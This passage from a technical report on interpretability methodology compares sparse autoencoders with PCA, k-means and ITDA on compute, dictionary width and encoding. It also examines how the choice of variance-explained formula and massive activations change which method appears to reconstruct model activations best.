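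Matching parameters favours PCA even more than matching width does. An SAE with PCA's 5.3 million parameters would have only about 1,152 latents, half of d, because it needs parameters for an encoder as well as a dictionary. k-means with the SAE's 302 million parameters could have 131,072 clusters, or 65,536 clusters that each have their own principal component. This combination of clusters and principal components beat TopK SAEs in the *SplInterp* toy experiment.

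A common rule for training is to count six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. PCA needs the covariance matrix of the activations, which takes about 2d² operations per token. Finding the principal components from this matrix adds roughly a small constant times d³ operations, which is negligible here. One pass of k-means compares every token with every centre, which takes 2dm operations per token. Karvonen and colleagues used the same token counts for the SAE and PCA in SAEBench.

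| Method | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | FLOP to encode one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 302 million | 500 million | 9.1 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| k-means | 151 million | 500 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ per pass | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| Full PCA | 5.3 million | 200 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁷ |

The SAE takes about 430 times as much computation to train as PCA. A factor of 2.5 comes from training on more tokens, and the remaining factor of about 170 is 6m/d. k-means saves much less computation than PCA does, because six passes over the data at the same width take as much as training the SAE.

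These estimates are for dense arithmetic, in which the computer multiplies by every weight, including those of inactive latents. A TopK SAE needs the full encoder product to find its k largest latents, but efficient code can skip most of the other work, which would reduce the training compute to about a sixth of the figure in the table.

The table also omits the compute used to run the language model to obtain the activations. At two operations per parameter, running half the layers of a 2-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations per token. For the SAE's 500 million tokens, that comes to 1 × 10¹⁸ operations, slightly more than training the SAE takes. PCA's 200 million tokens require 4 × 10¹⁷, about 190 times as many as computing the covariance matrix. With these operations included, the SAE uses only about five times as much compute as PCA. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also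 report that much of their training time went to generating activations or reading them from disk.

How much less compute PCA needs than an SAE depends on whether the activations are already stored. If they are, PCA needs several hundred times less. The saving is much smaller when the activations have to be generated for a single experiment, and most of it comes from using fewer tokens.

### What a wider dictionary changes

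Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and averaged their scores over L0s between 40 and 200. Scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose with width for all seven SAE designs.

Most designs got worse at separating concepts as width increased. One measure was *absorption*, which occurs when a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words that start with S may be active on 95% of them but miss the rest, because more specific latents represent the first letter of those words instead. This reduces the number of active latents (L0), which training rewards. Absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs.

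Another measure, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant clue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession. The experimenter switches off a few latents related to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at predicting profession. As width increased, the score fell for most designs and generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues write in their main text that disentanglement improves with width only for Matryoshka SAEs, but in an appendix chart caption they write that it also improves for ReLU SAEs, from a much lower starting point.

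Part of the decline could come from editing a fixed number of latents, since 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a wider dictionary. But when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 500, the decline persisted in the designs without a hierarchy. They suspect *feature splitting*, in which a wider SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones, so switching off a few no longer removes the whole concept.

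All these SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens, so compute rose in proportion to width. By the formula above, it was about 5.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the narrowest SAEs and 16 times that for the widest. The results show the effect of increasing latents and compute together, so they don't establish which width is best for a fixed amount of compute. With the compute that trains the narrowest SAE on 500 million tokens, the widest could train on only about 31 million.

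Separate checkpoints suggest such a short run would still do fairly well. Karvonen and colleagues scored TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents at several stages of training, and many of the scores showed most of their improvement by 50 million tokens. They caution that larger dictionaries may benefit more from further training, so the widest SAEs' reconstruction advantage could shrink if compute were equal.

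The loss of disentanglement is harder to attribute to too little training, because Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on at least 4 billion tokens. Across widths from 16,000 to one million latents, the wider SAEs had better reconstruction and autointerp scores but did worse on absorption and concept removal. A comparison with PCA should therefore include SAEs of several widths, because the width that reconstructs best may be a poor choice for editing concepts.

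### Gated and Switch SAEs

The choice of which budget to match also affects comparisons between SAE designs. In an ordinary SAE, the encoder determines both which latents are active and how large their coefficients are, and the L1 penalty shrinks those coefficients. A Gated SAE uses separate parts of the encoder for these two tasks and applies the penalty only to the part that selects active latents. The two parts share most of their weights, so the design adds only two parameters per latent.

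Each training step of a Gated SAE takes 50% more computation, because an extra term in the loss requires a second run of the decoder, which makes three large matrix products instead of two. To compensate, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs dictionaries 50% wider. The Gated SAEs still reconstructed better at equal L0 in nearly every comparison, and at many sites they needed only half the L0 for the same loss recovered. At equal width, their lead was larger. The direction of the result is therefore the same whether width, parameters or training compute is matched.

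However, the paper describes the widths inconsistently. In the main text and chart labels, the ordinary SAEs have the wider dictionaries, but the appendix lists 131,072 latents for most ordinary SAEs and 196,608 for Gated ones. If the appendix were right, the Gated SAEs would have had 2.25 times the training compute of the baselines. The appendix is probably wrong, since the main text explains why the baselines are wider and repeats this several times, but the discrepancy shows why each result should be reported with its exact width.

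Whether Switch SAEs do better or worse in a comparison depends on which budget is held equal. Mudide, Engels and colleagues introduced the design in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A Switch SAE consists of several smaller SAEs, called experts, and a router that sends each activation to one of them. The encoder computes only that expert's latents, so adding experts widens the dictionary with almost no extra compute per token.

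At equal FLOP per token, Switch SAEs with two, four and eight experts had a lower squared error and higher loss recovered than TopK, Gated and ReLU SAEs, and they improved as the number of experts grew. At equal width, Switch SAEs with 16 to 128 experts did consistently worse than TopK SAEs, though mostly better than Gated and ReLU SAEs. A researcher would therefore choose a Switch SAE if short of compute, but TopK for the best reconstruction from a dictionary of a given size.

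Width also overstates how many combinations of latents a Switch SAE can use. All of a token's active latents must come from the same expert, so with eight experts, specifying which latents are active takes only three more bits than in a TopK SAE the size of one expert.

### A dictionary of stored activations

Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA) builds its dictionary without gradient descent. Leask and colleagues start with a small dictionary of activations from the language model and go through a stream of new ones. They reconstruct each new activation from the current dictionary, and if the squared error exceeds a threshold, they rescale the activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary. A lower threshold produces a larger dictionary. Each latent is labeled with the text and token that produced the stored activation.

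ITDA encodes an activation with *matching pursuit*, a method from signal processing. It finds the dictionary direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and searches the whole dictionary again for the best match to what is left. It repeats this until it has used the permitted number of latents.

Leask and colleagues built their ITDA dictionaries from 1.2 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on hundreds of millions. They describe ITDA as about 100 times faster to train, but in their timings for GPT-2 Small it was 15 to 60 times faster. ITDA took 8 minutes on average, and an SAE took between 2 and 8 hours, depending on its width.

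On two Pythia models, ITDA generally recovered more of the language model's loss than ReLU SAEs but less than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, it did substantially worse than the SAEs. Leask and colleagues describe its autointerp scores as comparable overall, but say it falls behind recent designs such as TopK on interpretability tasks. They don't recommend it as a general replacement where good SAEs already exist.

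Leask and colleagues cut the ITDA dictionaries down to a fixed size to compare the methods at equal width. This may work against ITDA, since needing little compute is partly a reason to build a larger dictionary. At equal training time, ITDA could keep more latents, and a TopK SAE would get only a few minutes of training. Matching width is more relevant to someone with plenty of compute, while matching training time would be more relevant to someone studying a very large model. They built ITDA dictionaries for the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but could offer only selected examples for the 70-billion version, because collecting enough activations for a benchmark would have cost too much.

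Training takes less compute, but encoding each token takes more. An SAE encodes a token with one large matrix product, while straightforward matching pursuit needs a similar product for each latent it selects, so 64 of them at k = 64. With the dimensions used in the table, matching pursuit takes 1.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, compared with 3.0 × 10⁸ for the SAE.

Building an ITDA dictionary of 65,536 latents from 1.2 million tokens would take at most 2.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a fortieth of the compute used to train the SAE. But ITDA's matching pursuit takes more compute per token than the SAE's encoder, so their total compute would be equal after encoding about 46 million tokens, or roughly 100 million if the total includes collecting training activations. ITDA would use less compute in total for a benchmark that encodes a few million tokens, but more for a search through a billion tokens for the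 texts that activate each latent. Faster versions of matching pursuit can avoid most of the repeated work by storing the overlap between every pair of directions, but for this dictionary they would have to store 4.3 billion numbers.

### Separating the encoder from the dictionary

A method that uses more computation for encoding may reconstruct better even if its dictionary is no better. For instance, in the small example from the start of the report, the activation is (3, 5) after subtracting the offset, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). All the codes below use two latents.

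A simple encoder takes the dot product of the activation (3, 5) with each of three directions, getting 3, 5 and 5.8, and keeps the two largest values. The reconstruction is 5 × (0, 1) + 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 9.64), with a squared error of 21.8. The error is large because the two directions overlap, so the encoder counts part of the activation twice.

Matching pursuit also picks the third direction first, then subtracts its contribution, which leaves (−0.48, 0.36). If coefficients can't be negative, the best remaining match is (0, 1) with a coefficient of 0.36, and the final squared error is 0.23. The best code uses the first two directions with coefficients 3 and 5 and has no error. Matching pursuit misses it because it never drops a direction once it has picked it.

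A trained SAE encoder would do much better than the simple one here, because it can learn weights that allow for overlap. It still applies one rule to every activation, so its code may fall short of the best sparse code for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this shortfall the *amortisation gap*.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill et al., 2024) proves that the usual kind of SAE encoder must have an amortisation gap, meaning that it fails to find the optimal sparse codes even in a setting where they are recoverable in principle. The encoder computes m numbers from only d inputs and then applies a non-linear function. With ReLU, that function treats each number separately, so an active latent cannot suppress another that overlaps with it. The theorem does not establish how large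 the gap is for a language model.

Per-token PCA and k-means have no amortisation gap, because per-token PCA always finds the best code with k components and k-means checks every centre. An SAE's encoder doesn't always find the best code, so when an SAE beats per-token PCA, a better encoder for the same dictionary would increase its lead. The amortisation gap is therefore no reason to doubt an SAE's win, but it could explain some cases in which an SAE does worse.

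Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the encoders of trained SAEs with gradient pursuit, a faster relative of matching pursuit. They kept the coefficients non-negative, as in the SAEs. Finding the best code exactly was intractable with so many latents, so they treated gradient pursuit as a practical upper limit on what an encoder could achieve.

With the same encoding method for both, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ordinary one. Gated SAEs also lost less than ordinary SAEs from using their own encoders. Much of their advantage in the original comparison therefore seems to come from better encoding. Correcting shrinkage alone doesn't explain that advantage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took an ordinary SAE, kept its directions fixed and relearned only the scale and offset of its coefficients. This removed the shrinkage, but most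 of the gap to Gated SAEs remained.

In the same experiment, ordinary dictionaries trained at an L0 of about 100 unexpectedly worked better for codes with 10 active latents than ones trained at an L0 of 10. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs have many barely active latents, which raise the measured L0 without contributing much. Whatever the reason, comparing two dictionaries at the L0 of their original encoders may not show which is better for sparse codes.

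Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, put matching pursuit inside the SAE during training. Their MP-SAE uses the dictionary itself to find matches, so it needs no separate encoder weights. At equal width it has about half the parameters of an ordinary SAE, but at k = 10 it searches the dictionary ten times per input.

With 1,000 latents, MP-SAE reconstructed images of handwritten digits better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 tested. With k fixed at 10, it kept improving as the dictionary widened, while the other SAEs levelled off. Matching parameters would make MP-SAE's result even more impressive, because it could have twice the width. Matching encoding compute might lead to a different conclusion.

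The levelling-off also shows that the effect of width can depend on the encoder. Costa and colleagues point out that one-step encoding is guaranteed to work only when the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular, which is harder to achieve in a larger dictionary. MP-SAE's dictionary directions overlapped more than those of the other SAEs, but the latents it selected for any one image overlapped less. A one-step encoder might do poorly with the same dictionary. Testing at a single width could therefore hide most of the difference between the methods.

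These results come from small images, and the comparison changed the encoder and the dictionary together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion study of MP-SAE, describes it as a tool for data in which concepts form a hierarchy, and explicitly not as a superior design. It warns that MP-SAE may suit other data badly and that its step-by-step choices may not lead to the best overall code.

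To separate the effect of the dictionary from the effect of the encoding method, an experimenter can test each dictionary with both methods. Suppose an SAE and an ITDA dictionary have the same width and L0. If ITDA does better when the SAE uses its own encoder but worse when both use matching pursuit, ITDA's advantage comes from the encoding. ITDA also allows negative coefficients, so a fair test either forbids them for ITDA or allows them for both.

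The strongest available encoder may not be the right one for judging dictionaries. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a repeated search might find features the language model can't use, because the model's own layers read activations through fairly simple operations similar to an SAE's encoder. If so, the limited encoder is a useful constraint. They regard the question as open. A researcher who wants a compact description of activations can reasonably use the strongest encoder, but one who wants to know which features the model uses also needs evidence from the model's behaviour.

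### Data and tuning

The amount of training data also matters, and giving every method the same number of tokens isn't always fair. PCA estimates a single covariance matrix, and more data adds almost nothing once the components stop changing, while SAEs keep improving for longer. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used between 1.2 and 1.6 billion activations per SAE and found that the training loss levelled off after just over a billion, well short of the 20 billion tokens used in earlier work. A practical solution is to train each method until more data no longer noticeably changes its score, and to report how much it needed. When data is scarce, the experimenter should instead give every method the same small sample.

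The number of passes over the data also matters, since ITDA and exemplar partitioning make one while k-means normally makes several. The results of both one-pass methods depend on the order of the data, because an early activation can keep a similar later one out of the dictionary. Running them on several random orders would show how much the results vary.

Tuning can take more compute than the final run. SAEs need a separate training run for each point on a sparsity-fidelity curve, while one PCA fit provides the whole curve. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six L0s with each combination of design, width and layer. At the largest width, six runs take about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is about 2,600 times as much compute as the PCA fit, compared with 430 times for a single run. SAEs with a sparsity penalty may need additional runs to reach the intended L0s.

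Published compute figures usually leave out failed and exploratory runs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that their preliminary experiments used twice as much compute as the experiments in the paper, so the whole project used about three times the reported amount. For the smallest model, they tuned the learning rate on the baseline, ordinary SAEs, and then used the same value for Gated SAEs, which if anything favoured the baseline.

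Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size. This rules out differences in tuning effort, but a shared learning rate may suit some designs better than others. Trying the same number of settings for each method would address this, provided the experimenter chooses among them using separate data from the final test.

Simple methods should be tuned too. PCA has few settings, but centring, rescaling and the treatment of massive activations can all change its result. Liu and Han's convergence tests showed that such choices also matter for ICA. If an experimenter spends weeks tuning an SAE but runs ICA once with default settings, the difference in results may partly reflect the difference in tuning.

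## Measuring variance explained, and holding it equal

Researchers calculate the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in at least three ways, but papers report it as if it were one quantity. The choice of calculation can change which of two methods scores better. A few very large activations can also dominate the result, so a decomposition can explain more than 99% of the total variance while missing a third of the variance in the remaining activations.

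### Three formulas

Let xₙ be the activation of token n, x̂ₙ its reconstruction and μ the mean activation, with N tokens and d dimensions.

- *Pooled FVU* divides the summed squared error by the summed squared distance from the mean: Σₙ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / Σₙ‖xₙ − μ‖².
- *Per-token FVU* calculates a ratio for each token and averages the ratios: (1/N) Σₙ (‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / ‖xₙ − μ‖²).
- *Per-dimension FVU* calculates a ratio for each coordinate i and averages those: (1/d) Σᵢ (Σₙ(xₙᵢ − x̂ₙᵢ)² / Σₙ(xₙᵢ − μᵢ)²).

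Pooled FVU is the usual statistical definition, equal to one minus R². The following example compares two methods, P and S, on four tokens from a larger sample.

| | Squared distance from mean | Squared error, P | Squared error, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 97 | 1.94 | 9.7 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Token 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Pooled FVU** | | **0.043** | **0.103** |
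| **Per-token FVU** | | **0.605** | **0.175** |

P has the lower pooled FVU, but S has the lower per-token FVU. Both scores average the same four ratios, but pooled FVU weights each token by its squared distance from the mean. Token 1 therefore has 97% of the weight in the pooled score and 25% in the per-token score. P reconstructs that token very well and the other three badly.

The two formulas agree when a method's relative error doesn't depend on how far a token lies from the mean. Another problem with per-token FVU is that its denominators can be close to zero. Suppose 999 tokens have a ratio of 0.1, and one has a squared distance of 0.001 and a squared error of 0.5. That token's ratio is 500, which raises the average from 0.1 to 0.6.

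Per-dimension FVU depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 99 and 1, and a method leaves errors of 0.99 and 0.5. The per-dimension FVU is (0.01 + 0.5)/2 = 0.255, and the pooled FVU is 1.49/100 = 0.015. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each new coordinate has a variance of 50, and the errors average 0.745. The per-dimension FVU drops to 0.015, although the reconstruction is the same. The other two formulas use the lengths of whole vectors, which rotation doesn't change.

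The choice also matters for the baselines, because no other k fixed directions can beat fixed PCA on pooled FVU, but others may beat it on per-token FVU. To minimise per-token FVU, an experimenter would subtract the mean, rescale every activation to length 1 and find the principal directions of the result without subtracting a second mean. k-means and most SAEs also fit the summed squared error, so using per-token FVU means evaluating all of them on something they weren't trained to minimise.

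SAELens, a software library for training and evaluating SAEs, and SAEBench both used the per-token formula in early 2025. Stefan Heimersheim (2025), an interpretability researcher, published code that calculates both the pooled and per-token versions and labels the per-token one as SAEBench's. The libraries' code was easy to misread. It summed the squared errors over the dimensions of each activation, divided, and then averaged over tokens, but one researcher who checked it initially thought the sum ran over tokens. Heimersheim contacted SAEBench's developers about changing the formula or reporting both versions. A score from either library is therefore safe to reuse only after checking the formula in the version that produced it.

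For a set of Pythia-70M SAEs, Heimersheim found that the two versions were roughly proportional, though the ratio varied across layers. Either formula would rank those SAEs in nearly the same order, as long as the experimenter used it throughout. There is less reason to expect this when comparing SAEs with k-means or PCA, which may distribute their errors differently across tokens.

### A k-means result and its correction

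Heimersheim had found the difference between the formulas through an error in his own experiment. SAEs explain most of the variance in a model's activations, and he wanted to know whether this was evidence that activations are sums of sparse features. If the activations instead fell into clusters, a clustering method should reconstruct them about as well.

He ran k-means on the activations of Pythia-70M after layers 3 and 4, with 4,096 or 16,384 clusters to match the widths of public SAEs. He took the SAEs' scores from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and their results.

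Heimersheim also tried two variants. The first turns the cluster centres into a TopK SAE with k = 1. It subtracts the mean activation, rescales each centre to length 1, selects the centre with the largest dot product and uses that dot product as the coefficient. The second reconstructs the activation from n principal components and applies the clustering to the remainder, which gives an L0 of n + 1. He tried values of n from 1 to 500 and removed n clusters each time, so the total width didn't change.

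In his first report, k-means explained up to 90% of the variance with one cluster per token, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. PCA combined with clustering beat the SAEs at most L0s. SAEs therefore seemed to need about a hundred latents per token to explain as much variance as k-means did with one cluster.

A reader who tried to reproduce the result got only 60%, or 72% with Heimersheim's FVU code. The reader correctly suspected that the code hadn't subtracted the mean when calculating the variance, but fixing this hardly changed the result. Heimersheim's main error was comparing pooled FVU for k-means with per-token scores for the SAEs.

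When every method was scored with pooled FVU, k-means explained 72–87% of the variance. This was comparable to the most basic SAEs but below the better ones, which often explained more than 90%. PCA combined with clustering now did about as well as the basic SAEs. On a logarithmic plot of error against L0, the clustering and SAE results lay close to a single straight line. Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs.

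In the original plot, TopK SAEs with k = 20 scored below k-means at the same width, which was a warning sign. The k = 1 variant is also a TopK SAE, and it did slightly better than plain k-means, so a well-trained SAE with 20 active latents should do at least as well as k-means. When it doesn't, the experimenter should check the measurement and the training before drawing conclusions about the method.

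In a replication on GPT-2 with 3,072 clusters, the SAE had a clearer advantage. k-means explained about 87% of the variance, and an SAE with k = 32 explained about 95%. The SAE's FVU was therefore less than half that of k-means, at about 5% compared with 13%.

Another reader objected that k-means may have made several passes over its data while the SAEs made only one. If so, k-means got more out of each activation, but it also had far fewer of them. Heimersheim fitted it to 100,000 or one million activations, while Karvonen and colleagues trained their Gemma SAEs on 500 million. With 100,000 activations and 16,384 clusters, each cluster gets about six on average. Equalising the number of passes would therefore not have made the comparison fair, and could have widened the gap in data.

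The published code also shuffles the activations before dividing them into training and test sets, which may favour k-means because tokens from the same passage can end up in both. Splitting by passage would avoid this. The result may not carry over to larger models. One reader suggested that small models mostly represent individual tokens, which suits clustering, while an activation in a larger model may belong to several clusters at once.

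Heimersheim also tried k-means on random data and found that it explained 70–85% of the variance, but warned that he hadn't checked the code. If the figures are right, the random data can't have had equal variance in every direction. Choosing one of 16,384 clusters conveys 14 bits. By information theory, 14 bits can explain at most 3.7% of the variance (1 − 2^(−28/512)) in Gaussian data spread equally over 512 dimensions. Explaining 70% or more requires data that form clusters or have most of their variance in a few directions. Pythia-70M's activations have most of their variance in a single direction.

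### A few tokens can dominate the score

Delisle and Tan measured the same layer-3 activations in Pythia-70M and found that the first principal component accounted for 82% of the variance. If the proportion was similar in Heimersheim's data, a k-means score of 87% could mean that the clusters reproduced this component perfectly and explained only 28% of the remaining variance. His passages were probably longer on average, so his data would contain fewer first tokens and the proportion may have been lower.

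The cause is massive activations, which occur on a small number of tokens and point in nearly the same direction. If the first component holds a share w of the variance, pooled FVU splits into two parts:

FVU(total) = w × FVU(first component) + (1 − w) × FVU(rest)

Delisle and Tan's SAEs reconstructed the first component almost perfectly, and errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. The FVU of the other components is therefore very close to the total FVU divided by 1 − w. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w is 0.00112, so the FVU outside the first component is about 890 times the reported FVU. The table shows their results on held-out text for six of the models, with k = 64.

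| Model | Variance in first component | Total variance explained | Variance explained outside first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 99.56% | 85.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.92% | 97.96% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 99.17% | 74.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 95.33% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 93.33% | 78.3% |

The SAE for Qwen explains the largest share of total variance but the smallest share of the variance outside the first component. Total variance explained mostly measures how dominant the first component is, so it is almost useless for comparing SAEs across models.

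The first component can also hide a large difference between methods on the same model. In GPT-2, PCA with the first component and the next 64 would explain about 98.3% of the total variance, compared with 99.6% for the SAE. Of the variance outside the first component, the same PCA reconstruction explains about 46%, compared with about 86% for the SAE.

Per-token FVU gives massive activations less weight, but they still affect it by moving the mean. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens have very large activations. Delisle and Tan's numbers imply that these lie roughly 3,000 units from the other tokens along the first component, which would put the mean about 42 units away from the ordinary tokens. This adds about 1,800 to an ordinary token's squared distance from the mean, while all the variance outside the first component comes to about 4,100. Around 30% of the denominator is then a fixed distance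 that any method can reproduce with its constant offset. (The estimate assumes that ordinary tokens lie close together along the first component.)

Removing the first component from the score doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Qwen, the 1.9% of tokens with very large activations still account for about a quarter of the standard SAE's squared error outside that component. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with the first component removed, this error fell by 34%, but two-thirds of the improvement came from those tokens, and the error on ordinary tokens fell by only 15%. Reporting the error separately for the two groups of tokens would show this difference.

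The same thing happens in image models. In DINOv2, a model that represents images as a grid of patches, the first component accounted for 96% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs had an FVU of 0.013 in total but 0.343 outside that component. Adding *registers*, extra tokens where the model can store intermediate results, reduced the first component's share to about 4% and nearly eliminated the difference between the two FVUs.

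### Masking, centring and normalising

The simplest remedy is to leave out the tokens with massive activations. In many models, these activations occur mainly at the first position of a text, often on a special token that marks its beginning. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the first component's share of the variance dropped from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B because that model also has massive activations at other positions.

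Filtering by length is more reliable. Delisle and Tan tested it on Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs whose developers had removed extreme activations during training without stating the cutoff. In the early and middle layers, the FVU outside the first component was 92 to 220 times the total FVU when they evaluated on all tokens. They then removed activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations and reduced the ratio to about 1.03, so the exact cutoff hardly mattered here.

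If an experimenter filters out massive activations, every method should be fitted and scored on the same filtered set. Otherwise PCA may use its first component to fit tokens that were excluded from the SAE's training data. The language model still uses the massive activations, so the experimenter has to put them back, unchanged, before measuring the model's loss.

Centring affects both the decomposition and the denominator. In the example from the start of the report, a squared error of 0.36 and a variance of 12 gave an FVU of 3%. If the mean has a squared length of 24 and the experimenter doesn't subtract it, the denominator rises to 36 and the FVU falls to 1%. A method that outputs the mean for every token explains none of the variance, but its score under the uncentred formula would be 67%. The mean should also come from the same data for every method. Using a training mean to score text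 from a different source increases the denominator and lowers every method's FVU.

Normalising rescales each activation to the same length, which gives every token about the same weight. If the experimenter subtracts the dataset mean first and undoes the rescaling at the end, the average squared error in the normalised space equals per-token FVU in the original space. Pooled FVU can therefore differ greatly before and after normalisation. OpenAI's public SAEs for GPT-2 centre and normalise each token's activation before encoding it. For one of them, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the first component was 10.9 times the total in the original space but only 1.03 times in the normalised space. Both spaces are valid, but the original one gives more weight to errors on large activations.

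Normalising can also change which method appears best. Training an SAE on whitened activations gives more weight to small principal components. On Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39% compared with a standard SAE, slightly more than the 38% from removing that component before training. But whitening also raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard SAE's, while removing the component lowered it. Whitening therefore ranks last of the three methods on total error but first on error outside the first component.

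The right treatment may also differ between layers. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component accounted for 93–94% of the variance in layers 3 and 12 but only 11% in the last layer. Total variance explained could therefore drop sharply in the last layer even if the SAEs reconstructed the other components equally well in every layer.

### Comparing L0 at equal variance explained

An experimenter can read a sparsity-fidelity curve vertically, by fixing L0 and comparing FVU, or horizontally, by fixing FVU and comparing how many active latents each method needs. The horizontal reading is closer to what someone inspecting the latents wants to know, since every active latent is one more thing to interpret.

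Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs show how different the two readings can look. Each SAE has 3,072 latents, and the values are medians over ten training runs.

| k | Total variance explained | Variance explained outside first component |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.17% | 81.7% |
| 64 | 99.32% | 85.1% |
| 128 | 99.49% | 88.7% |

The total rises by 0.32 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while the number of active latents quadruples. If one method explained 99.17% with 32 active latents and another explained 99.49% with 128, a reader might reasonably call them equal and prefer the first. But if both used 64 and scored 99.17% and 99.49%, the same gap would be a large difference in efficiency, because the higher-scoring SAE would match an ordinary SAE with 128 active latents, while the other would only match one with 32.

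The curve is flat because error falls slowly as L0 rises. Doubling k from 32 to 64 reduced the FVU outside the first component by 19%, and doubling k again reduced it by a further 24%. Over a short range, FVU is roughly proportional to L0 raised to the power −a, where a is about 0.30 for the first doubling and 0.39 for the second. Reducing FVU by a factor of r therefore takes about r^(1/a) times as many active latents. If one method's FVU is 10% lower at equal L0, the other method needs 31% to 42% more active latents to match it.

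In the earlier comparison of dictionary widths, for example, doubling the width of the GPT-2 SAE at k = 64 lowered the FVU by only 1.8 percentage points, to 0.131. Interpolating between k = 64 and k = 128 with both axes logarithmic suggests that the SAE with the original width would need about 89 active latents to reach 0.131, or 39% more. At equal FVU, the wider SAE therefore uses about 25 fewer latents per token, though its dictionary takes twice the storage.

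For PCA, the bound used earlier can replace a full curve. It assumes that each component after the first 64 explains as much variance as the average of those 64. In Pythia-6.9B, the SAE explained 71.8% of the variance outside the first component with 64 latents. Fixed PCA would need at least 181 components to match that, and per-token PCA at least 128, so the SAE needs at most half as many active directions as per-token PCA. PCA probably needs many more components than these minimums, because its later components explain less and less variance.

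k-means has only one point on the plot, so the experimenter has to find the SAE that matches it. The researcher who replicated Heimersheim's result on GPT-2 had earlier found that a TopK SAE with k = 4 did about as well as k-means. At equal FVU, k-means therefore used one latent where the SAE used about four. The difference in code length is larger. If both dictionaries had 3,072 entries, naming a cluster takes about 12 bits, while naming four latents and sending their coefficients at 8 bits each takes about 74. This was an informal test, but it suggests that k-means can be the more compact description when a high error is acceptable.

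A horizontal comparison needs more precision than a vertical one, because where the curve is flat, a small error in FVU becomes a larger error in L0. In one test on Qwen-2.5-7B, the FVU outside the first component averaged 0.323 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.008, or 2.6%. If Qwen's curve has about the same slope as GPT-2's, this corresponds to a variation of roughly 7% in L0. The target also has to lie within the range that both methods reach, since extrapolating a curve would magnify errors further.

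When the first component accounts for most of the variance, the experimenter should also match the methods' error outside that component. In Qwen, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in total variance explained equals 89 points of the remaining variance, so two methods that both round to 99.9% could differ greatly in how much of the remaining variance they explain. In GPT-2, the same difference equals about 3 points.

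Matching on FVU is especially useful before comparing dictionaries on something other than reconstruction. A dictionary that explains half the variance may have more readable latents because it leaves out the parts that are hard to describe. Comparing readability at the same FVU removes this advantage.

Matching first and running the slow tests afterwards also saves time. SAEBench's documentation page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, estimates that the full set of tests takes about 115 minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card, after a single 177-minute setup, for SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Testing six SAEs for each of two methods would take about 26 hours. An experimenter could instead calculate FVU for all twelve, choose three pairs with nearly equal values and run the full tests on only those six SAEs, which would take about 14 hours.

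## Squared error against the model's own loss

Squared error weights all directions equally, but the model's later layers do not. One decomposition can therefore have a lower squared error than another and still raise the model's loss more when its reconstructions replace the model's activations. This is a particular risk for PCA because it chooses its directions by variance alone.

### Variance and sensitivity

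Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9 and 1. Errors e₁ and e₂ in these coordinates raise the model's next-token loss by 0.01e₁² + 0.5e₂², so an error in the second coordinate raises the loss 50 times as much as an equal error in the first. With one latent, fixed PCA keeps the first coordinate. The table compares fixed PCA with a decomposition that keeps the second coordinate, in a model whose intact loss is 3.0.

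| Decomposition | Squared error | FVU | Patched loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed PCA, keeps the first coordinate | 1 | 0.10 | 3.50 |
| Alternative, keeps the second coordinate | 9 | 0.90 | 3.09 |

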